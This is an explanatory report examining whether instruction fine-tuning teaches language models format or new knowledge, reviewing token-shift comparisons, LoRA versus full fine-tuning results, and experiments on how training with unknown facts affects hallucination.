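# Does Instruction Fine-Tuning Add Format or New Knowledge? The Evidence and What It Shows

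## The claim and the terms it depends on

Instruction fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, is a stage in making AI assistants. Developers take a language model that can continue any piece of text and train it further on example requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer requests. A common view in machine learning is that this stage teaches the model how to phrase and lay out an answer, while the content comes from pre-training, an earlier and much larger stage.

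People who hold this view often cite two studies. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared the word choices of models before and after tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on facts it could not previously produce. Whether the two results together support the common view depends a good deal on what "knowledge" means and which kind of training is at issue.

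### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts well across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. A program generates text with it by picking a likely token, appending it to the text, and repeating.

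That procedure doesn't specifically train a model to answer requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. The Decoder's news report on the release, *OpenAI*, prints two replies to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by tuning GPT-3, answered in one simple sentence that people travelled to the moon, photographed what was there and sent the photographs home for everyone to look at.

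GPT-3's reply is a poor answer but a reasonable continuation. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes this kind of reply to the lists of questions that webpages contain. Base models also repeat the question, add background to it, or answer incoherently, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), responses to users' requests from the base version of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, won only 2.4% of comparisons against those from an instruction-tuned version.

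A base model can answer questions without tuning if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. The usual method is to put a few worked question-and-answer pairs before the real question. The experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) use three such pairs, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. Researchers can use this method to find out what a base model can already do, which they need to know before they can say what tuning adds.

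Instruction tuning continues the training on a different kind of text, in which each example pairs an instruction with a response. The model receives the instruction and predicts the response one token at a time. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual response tokens more probable. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The moon-landing replies therefore show the combined effect of both stages. The claim concerns instruction tuning alone, though some of the evidence for it comes from models that went through both.

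### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers can let the training change every weight in the model, or only a small added set. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the response token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it, and $\Phi$ stands for all the weights. Training starts from the pre-trained weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The change $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the model itself, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion.

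Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a cheaper method. A layer of the model multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The experimenter chooses the rank $r$ and keeps it small. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 8, which Ghosh and colleagues used on smaller models, $B$ and $A$ together hold 196,608 numbers, or about 0.13% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

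The saving limits what the adapter (the added pair of matrices) can do, because everything it contributes passes through $r$ numbers in the middle. It can therefore push a layer's output along at most $r$ directions, however long the training runs. Hu and colleagues note that raising the rank to that of the original matrices, and adapting all of them, roughly recovers the flexibility of full fine-tuning. A finding about LoRA at low rank may or may not hold for full fine-tuning, and Ghosh and colleagues got different results from the two.

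### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that tuning adds little is older than the 2024 studies. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. They reasoned that the procedure had limited ability to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training.

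In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its standard wording. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

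"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the hypothesis that tuning mostly teaches style. If it does, a small number of examples should be enough, so the team tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 400, the how-to site wikiHow 200 and a Reddit writing forum 150. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose prompts on varied subjects and kept the responses uniform in style. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

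These figures reflect both the effect of tuning and differences between the underlying models. The comparison with Alpaca 65B separates these better, because Alpaca 65B is the same LLaMA base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on a smaller LLaMA model, better responses and more varied prompts raised the scores, while more examples of the same kind had little effect.

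In a forum post titled *MetaAI*, a critic objected that Zhou and colleagues' evaluation of LIMA was too limited. According to the post, they ran no benchmark tests, tried their safety prompts only on LIMA, and added ties to wins, so LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 consists of 18% wins and 25% ties.

*Response tuning* trains a model on responses without their instructions, so the training data never shows which response belongs to which request. In a later paper, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Llama-2-7B tuned this way still won 43.3% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version. Much of the ability to match a response to a request must therefore already have been in the base model.

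### Format, facts and access

The hypothesis uses the terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" without defining them. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) blame this for much of the dispute over the hypothesis, and propose a definition based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. A simpler division is enough for the 2024 studies. Training might change the format of a model's answers, the facts it has stored, or its access to facts and skills it already has.

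Gekhman and colleagues' data includes the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize, and the answer is Punta Gorda.

Format is how the model delivers an answer. One model outputs only "Punta Gorda". Another answers in a full sentence, then adds a line about the town and an offer of further help. A third gives the name and then generates another question. Training could change any of these outputs into any other without changing which capital the model names.

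Training adds a fact if the model could not produce "Punta Gorda" under any prompt beforehand, and can afterwards.

Access is how reliably the model produces something it already has. When Gekhman and colleagues asked a base model this question with different worked examples in each prompt, its top answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the capital of the whole country. Whether the model gave the right answer depended on the prompt. Suppose that after training it answers Punta Gorda every time. It hasn't gained a fact, since it could already produce this one. But more than its format has changed, because users who would have gotten the wrong answer before now get the right one.

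Changes in access can be large. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), one of the papers that established instruction tuning, tested a Google model of 137 billion weights on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions. The base model got 18.4% right with only the question and 55.1% with ten worked examples in front. The instruction-tuned version got 55.0% with no examples, and its tuning data excluded every dataset of this type, where questions come without a passage to consult. The simplest explanation is that tuning had the same effect as the ten examples, although the two models could have reached similar scores by getting different questions right.

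The same pattern appears for a skill, translating French to English. The base model scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and 34.7 when given five examples. The tuned model scored 35.5 without any examples.

Other cases are harder to classify. On the first part of a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, guessing would score 33.3%. The base model scored about 39% with or without examples, and the tuned model scored 47.7%. Tuning may have taught the model part of a skill, or it may have brought out an ability that five examples could not. Researchers can try only a limited number of prompts, so failing to find an ability in a base model is weaker evidence than finding one.

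The two 2024 studies also define "knowledge" differently. In a footnote, Ghosh and colleagues define it to include both factual information and task skills. Gekhman and colleagues restrict it to facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, located in, France). A model that learned to translate would therefore have gained knowledge only under the first definition, and an experiment built on subject-relation-object facts does not measure translation. Gekhman and colleagues also say that fine-tuning helps by teaching models to use what they already know "more efficiently".

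### Two readings of the claim

"Instruction tuning does not add knowledge" can mean that, with the datasets, sizes and methods that developers commonly use, tuned models have few facts or skills that their base models lacked. Evidence for this claim has to come from typical datasets, and an unusual counterexample would not refute it.

The sentence can also mean that fine-tuning *cannot* add knowledge, whatever data is used. One clear case of a model that learned facts through fine-tuning and could use them would refute this claim.

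Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills", which readers could easily take in the second sense. But in the body of the paper, they limit the finding to instruction tuning at its current open-source scale. They also warn readers not to confuse instruction tuning with fine-tuning in general, which developers may use to improve a model's knowledge with other kinds of data. Gekhman and colleagues also qualify their claim that models "struggle" to acquire new facts through fine-tuning, explaining that they mean models learn these facts slowly.

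### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from the two studies to the common view runs as follows.

1. After instruction tuning, most of the tokens that a model picks are the ones its base model would have picked in the same place.
2. In fine-tuning, a model learns unknown facts slowly, and at a cost to the facts it could already produce.
3. Whatever tuning adds that is not a new fact is format.

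Therefore, instruction tuning adds format and not knowledge.

The first premise rests on a comparison devised by Lin and colleagues, who found that 77.7% of a tuned model's tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token. Ghosh and colleagues then applied the comparison to models they had tuned themselves. The second premise is Gekhman and colleagues' result. The third comes from none of these studies, but the argument needs it because a count of unchanged tokens and a rate of learning are not enough to determine what the remaining changes consist of.

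## What changes in a model's word choices after instruction tuning

If instruction tuning mostly changes format, a tuned model should choose different words from its base model when it opens or arranges an answer, but the same words when it states facts. Lin and colleagues devised a token-by-token comparison that checks this, and Ghosh and colleagues applied it to both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

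### Comparing two models token by token

The tuned model writes a response to a request, always picking its most probable token. For each position in the response, the researchers then give the base model the request and everything the tuned model had written up to that point, and record the probability that the base model assigns to every possible next token.

They compare the two models in three ways. The base probability is the probability that the base model gives to the token the tuned model picked. The base rank is that token's place in the base model's list, from most to least probable. A token of rank 1 is "unshifted", one of rank 2 or 3 is "marginal", and anything lower on the list is "shifted". KL divergence compares the two full lists of probabilities. One common form is

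$$D = \sum_{v} P_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and grows as they diverge.

Suppose a tuned model answers the earlier question about Toledo District with "Sure! The capital is Punta Gorda." The table uses invented numbers and treats each word as one token.

| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Base probability | Base rank | Class |
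|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | What | 0.002 | 40 | shifted |
| ! | , | 0.30 | 2 | marginal |
| The | The | 0.45 | 1 | unshifted |
| capital | capital | 0.80 | 1 | unshifted |
| is | is | 0.60 | 1 | unshifted |
| Punta | Belmopan | 0.40 | 2 | marginal |
| Gorda | Gorda | 0.98 | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 0.85 | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight tokens are unshifted, and the only shifted one is "Sure", which has no factual content. At the sixth position, the base model would have named the wrong town, but that token is classed as marginal, so counting only shifted tokens makes it look as if tuning changed little besides the format. KL divergence is more sensitive to this change. If the base model splits its probability 0.4 to 0.6 between Punta and Belmopan, and the tuned model splits it 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence at that position is about 0.55. At "Gorda", where both models are nearly certain,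 it is close to zero.

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 requests, using Llama-2-7B and Meta's chat version of it. They found that 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. In one response, most of the tokens giving the answer "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The tokens that shifted most often were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which introduce a point, start a list or begin a refusal.

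Meta trained the chat model with human feedback as well as instruction tuning, so comparing this pair alone can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Lin and colleagues also tested two models with instruction tuning only, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. Fewer than 8% of words shifted in these models too, and the words that shifted were similar. Base and tuned models differed most at the start of a response. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

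### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Ghosh and colleagues started from five base models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, Mistral with 7 billion, and Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion. They tuned them on datasets ranging from LIMA, which has 1,000 examples, to Tulu-V2-Mix, a collection of open instruction datasets with 326,000 examples in total. They tested the tuned models on 800 prompts from Lin and colleagues' set and on 216 medical prompts. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Four people with doctorates in science or engineering also examined responses, looking up each factual phrase online.

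Models tuned with LoRA stayed close to their base models, and the KL divergence was concentrated in the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence. The tokens that shifted were mostly words such as "However" and "typically". With full fine-tuning, the divergence was larger and more even across the sentence, and all kinds of words shifted. Under both methods, larger models shifted less than smaller ones.

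Ghosh and colleagues report that LoRA training on 52 or even 326 times more data did not significantly improve any of the five scores. They take this as evidence that LoRA training adds no new knowledge or skills from the data. The factuality scores below are for Llama-2 on the 800 general prompts, after training on Tulu-V2-Mix or a sample of it.

| Model size | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 | Full, 1,000 examples | Full, 326,000 |
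|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.48 | 3.72 | 2.13 | 3.35 |
| 13 billion | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 70 billion | 4.25 | 4.43 | 3.12 | 3.75 |

At every model size, LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning with 326,000. But full fine-tuning gained much more from the extra data than LoRA did. For the smallest model, LoRA's lead fell from 1.35 points to 0.37. Ghosh and colleagues say that full fine-tuning may add knowledge at larger scales. But the scores would also rise if more data only repaired damage from training on a small dataset, so the trend is suggestive at best.

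Their medical comparison is weaker than they describe. They write that a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples outperformed a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical ones. For the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, their detailed results show almost equal factuality on the medical prompts, 4.35 for LoRA and 4.37 for full fine-tuning. For the 70-billion-weight model, LoRA leads 4.56 to 4.21, but the listed full fine-tuning scores match those of the 13-billion-weight model on all five aspects, which may be a copying error.

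The Mistral results also call for cautious interpretation. After full fine-tuning on 52,000 general examples, Mistral scored 1.20 for factuality and 1.77 for clarity, compared with 4.29 and 4.88 with LoRA. A model that had only picked up some false facts should still write clearly. Scores this low suggest that the training run failed, in which case they are weak evidence of what instruction tuning teaches.

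### Where the false statements came from

Full fine-tuning did transfer content from the training data, though often into answers where it didn't belong. Ghosh and colleagues had annotators mark hallucinated phrases, meaning phrases that were false or unhelpful in answering the request, and then look for training examples that could have supplied them. The annotators traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases for LoRA. One model, when asked about the largest and shortest words in English, reused content from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

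These percentages are shares of the hallucinated phrases, so they don't show how often either kind of model hallucinated. The tracing also relied on the annotators' judgement of which example a phrase came from. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected example, retrain the model and see whether the phrase disappears. Still, the large gap between the methods suggests that full fine-tuning changes more than format. A model that repeats details from its training data in answer to the wrong question has stored some of that data but hasn't gained useful knowledge, which is what Ghosh and colleagues mean when they say that tuning fails.

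A change in format can also produce false statements. LIMA's responses average about 2,500 tokens, and a Llama-2 model fully fine-tuned on them wrote about 1,160 tokens per response. The same model tuned on Alpaca, whose responses average 270 tokens, wrote about 420. Ghosh and colleagues found that models trained on long responses often began correctly and then invented details to fill out the answer. Hallucinations fell when they trained on LIMA responses that GPT-4 had shortened. A model can therefore score lower on factuality after tuning because its answers are longer, even if it has lost no stored facts.

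### What the comparison can miss

The base model receives the tuned model's words at every position, and those words may steer its predictions. Lin and colleagues found that an untuned model could fluently complete an answer once the text began "Thank you for asking! The". In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small tuned model supplied stylistic tokens to a 70-billion-parameter base model. A few of these tokens narrowed the base model's likely continuations to a range typical of tuned models.

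Both findings fit the view that the facts come from pre-training, because a polite opening contains no facts. Later in a response, however, the preceding text does contain facts. After "Punta", a base model needs to know little about Belize to continue with "Gorda". This probably explains part of the agreement between the models towards the end of a response. The 77.7% figure therefore does not estimate how much of the response the base model would have written alone.

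Lin and colleagues have better evidence on that point. They gave base models a general instruction and three worked examples in the style of an assistant, then let them write whole responses. The examples were the same for every request, so they could not supply the facts that most requests called for. In the team's evaluation, base models prompted this way matched or surpassed the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, so much of what users value in a tuned model's responses must already have been available from its base model. Tuning may still have added particular facts that the evaluation did not test.

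Averaging over tokens can also hide new facts. If a model changes one token in a hundred, and that token is the name of a town it could not previously produce, it has learned a fact even though 99% of its tokens are unshifted. *ADEPT* (2025) reports effective "knowledge injection" with very little disruption to the model's token choices, though in a different kind of training, where developers continue pre-training on text from a specialised field.

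The size of the shift also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics and found smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same for reasoning tasks, and added that much of the shift from supervised training seemed to concern "what to say" and how to present it, as well as how to reason. The size of the shift is not enough to tell these apart, so a researcher has to look at which tokens changed, as Lin and colleagues did.

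Ghosh and colleagues' factuality scores don't measure whether a model learned facts from its tuning data, because their 800 prompts ask about general subjects and were not selected to match those facts. A model could learn a hundred facts from Tulu-V2-Mix and never be asked about any of them. The scores do show that tuning on these datasets did not make the models more accurate in general.

Ghosh and colleagues studied single requests rather than conversations, used mainly general-purpose datasets, and did not study preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta's chat version of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 outperformed all the models they tuned from that base. They attribute this to human feedback or to larger and better data.

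### The learning rate and the choice of layers

Some of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate Ghosh and colleagues used, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. They used the same rate, 0.00005, for both methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested many rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and closer to 15 times for runs of under about 100 steps. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* describes keeping the full fine-tuning rate when switching to LoRA as a common mistake.

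The exact ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is uncertain. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best rate for LoRA shifts with adapter size, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. But if the ratio is anywhere near ten, no single rate can be close to the best for both methods.

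If a learning rate of 0.00005 was about right for full fine-tuning, the LoRA models were probably under-trained, which alone would keep their word choices close to the base model's. If it was about right for LoRA, it was roughly ten times too high for full fine-tuning, which could explain the Mistral results and some of the lost factuality. Both explanations are inferences from later work on other models. Under-training is most plausible for the runs on 1,000 examples, which lasted about 94 steps, and less plausible for those on 326,000 examples, which lasted about 30,000 steps. Repeating the experiment with a learning rate chosen separately for each method would help test these explanations.

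LoRA's results also depend on which layers it adapts. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) process each position separately. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did worse on attention layers alone than on feed-forward layers alone, even with about the same number of trainable weights. Ghosh and colleagues don't say which layers they adapted in either their description of the set-up or their reproducibility note. They varied the rank from 2 to 32 and saw no substantial change, but that doesn't test the effect of the learning rate or the choice of layers.

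Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA, with a suitable learning rate and adapters on all layers, performed the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. The lab measured how well the models predicted text, not whether their answers were true, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ghosh and colleagues. But it makes it doubtful that LoRA generally learns only how to start a sentence. That finding may be specific to the set-up Ghosh and colleagues used.

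### How much an adapter can store

Another possible explanation is that a LoRA adapter is too small to hold many facts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the limit in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information that no model could predict from its pre-training. If the trained model could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference.

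On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with about 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of similar size on attention layers. On the 500-million-weight version of Qwen2.5, they stored more than four times as much.

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits each, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, a figure Tan and colleagues extrapolated from models of at most 1.5 billion weights. By the same arithmetic, an adapter of rank 8, the rank Ghosh and colleagues used, could hold about 40 million bits. That is enough for the two small datasets they used most. LIMA's responses come to about 2.5 million tokens and Alpaca's to about 14 million, and Thinking Machines Lab estimates that such text contains around one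 bit of information per token. If the adapters covered all the layers, lack of space does not explain why they learned so little from these datasets.

How often a fact is repeated may explain more. Tan and colleagues planted random identification numbers in the training data of a rank-4 adapter, as answers to questions about fictitious users. They trained the adapter for three passes over the data. It stored on average 4.5 of an eight-digit number's 26.4 bits when the number appeared once in the data, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. A general instruction dataset may well mention a given obscure fact only once.

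Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested adapters on material closer to ordinary facts: fictional telephone directories, false statements that contradict what a model learned in pre-training, and the contents of 15 recent research papers. Adapters learned all three to some extent. Their capacity was finite and grew with rank, and adapters on feed-forward and early layers memorised more than those on attention or late layers. At a fixed threshold of accuracy, low-rank adapters stored the most per weight, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight rose with rank. These results need not conflict, because Back, Lee and colleagues measured accurate recall of facts, while Tan and colleagues measured bits of random text.

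The form of the training data made a large difference for the research papers. Back and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the original text or questions and answers written from it, then had a language model grade its answers to new questions. The average score was 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after the questions and answers. Instruction datasets also consist largely of requests and answers, so if models learn few facts from them, the format is a less likely reason than which facts the datasets contain, how often they repeat them, and how developers run the training.

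## What happens when the training data contains facts the model does not know

Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues measured whether a model learned the facts in its training data and how learning them affected its existing knowledge. They sorted facts by whether a base model could already produce them, trained the model on different mixtures of these facts, and tested it on facts outside the training data.

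### Sorting facts by what the base model can produce

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions about people, places and works, with answers from the database Wikidata. The base model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. For each question, the team built ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples of the same kind of question. They collected 17 answers per prompt. One was greedy, meaning the model always picked the most probable next token, and 16 were sampled, meaning it picked tokens partly at random. They checked whether each of the question's 170 answers exactly matched the correct one.

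| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
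| Unknown | never correct | never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The categories describe a model's answers, which are an imperfect guide to what it has stored. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. Lucky guesses may explain part of this gap, since there are few countries and the model had 170 tries at each question. Exact matching causes the opposite error by rejecting some correct answers. For example, "Minnesota" would have counted as wrong for the location of Hubbard County, even though the county is in Minnesota. Of 100 non-matching answers the team checked, ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the expected answer.

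A model may also store a fact that it never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. If PaLM 2-S is similar, it had stored some of its Unknown facts but did not produce them, and training on those facts would have improved access to them instead of adding them.

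Much larger models also store facts that they can't reliably produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and checked whether they could supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do this for 95–98% of the facts. But when asked without that text, in different wordings and in both directions, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts unless they could reason before answering.

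### Training on Unknown facts

In each run, Gekhman and colleagues fully fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share that were Unknown from run to run. They compared the early-stopping version, which did best on a separate set of questions and usually came after five to ten passes through the data, with the version after 50 passes, which answered every training question correctly.

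By the early stopping point, the model had learned most of the facts in the three Known categories but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training data barely changed test accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, models trained on the mixture did worse than models trained on its Known examples alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Having fewer Known examples therefore does not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

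The team also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives their accuracy on test questions, in percent, at early stopping and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
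| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |

Long training on Unknown facts cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6% to 55.8%. Equally long training on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts did little harm.

These accuracy scores can stand in for a hallucination rate because of how the team built the test. No subject or answer appears in both the training and the test questions, so training cannot supply the test answers. The models also got almost none of the Unknown test questions right. So when one tuned model scores lower than another, nearly all the difference must come from facts the base model could produce. The team counts a wrong answer about such a fact as a hallucination, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it but no longer produces it.

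To estimate the effect of each kind of fact, the team fitted an equation to the results after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{N} - 8.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{Known}}$ and $N_{\text{Unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer. If a dataset is half Known and half Unknown, and the model has learned all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.05, or about 40.1%. Once the model has learned all the Unknown examples too, the prediction falls by about 3.7 points to 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5, or 36.4%. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and 50 passes, from 43.0% to 38.8%, so the predicted fall is about right, but both predicted accuracies are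 two to three points too low.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, such as who founded an organisation. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points for the kinds used in training.

Replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. For the half-and-half dataset, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both stopping points. But at early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. It must have responded "I don't know" to some questions that it could have answered correctly.

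### Why MaybeKnown examples helped most

Accuracy after fine-tuning depends on which known facts the examples contain, a choice that should make little difference if fine-tuning taught only format. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. The two datasets had the same size, question templates and short answers, so a difference in format cannot explain the gap. Most of the gain was on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%.

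Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, because the choice of examples affects how well a model can use the knowledge it already has. In this report's terms, the MaybeKnown examples improved access. This is evidence that tuning can do more than add new facts or teach format.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only full fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on HighlyKnown facts held out of the training data.

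On the smallest model, held-out accuracy reached 93% within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. On the two larger models, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower than for versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by 18 to 21 points across the three models.

The team then tried several ways to limit the damage. These are the results for the smallest model.

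| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

When training could change only the attention layers, the model learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions, but picked up almost none of the new facts. Learning to answer in a given format and learning new facts are therefore at least partly separable. Getting the same effect in the larger models required restricting training further, to a single component of the attention layers.

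LoRA learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts when adapters were on all the layers and training continued until the model stopped improving. This result is relevant to Ghosh and colleagues' claim that LoRA training adds no knowledge. LoRA also lost many old facts, though somewhat fewer than full fine-tuning did.

Self-distillation came closest to teaching the model the new facts without making it forget the old ones. The team first trained the model for one pass on known facts, to teach it the question-and-answer format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on both known and new facts, penalising it when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak. The penalty still worked when it covered only the 76 tokens that the copy rated most probable at each position, but had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens.

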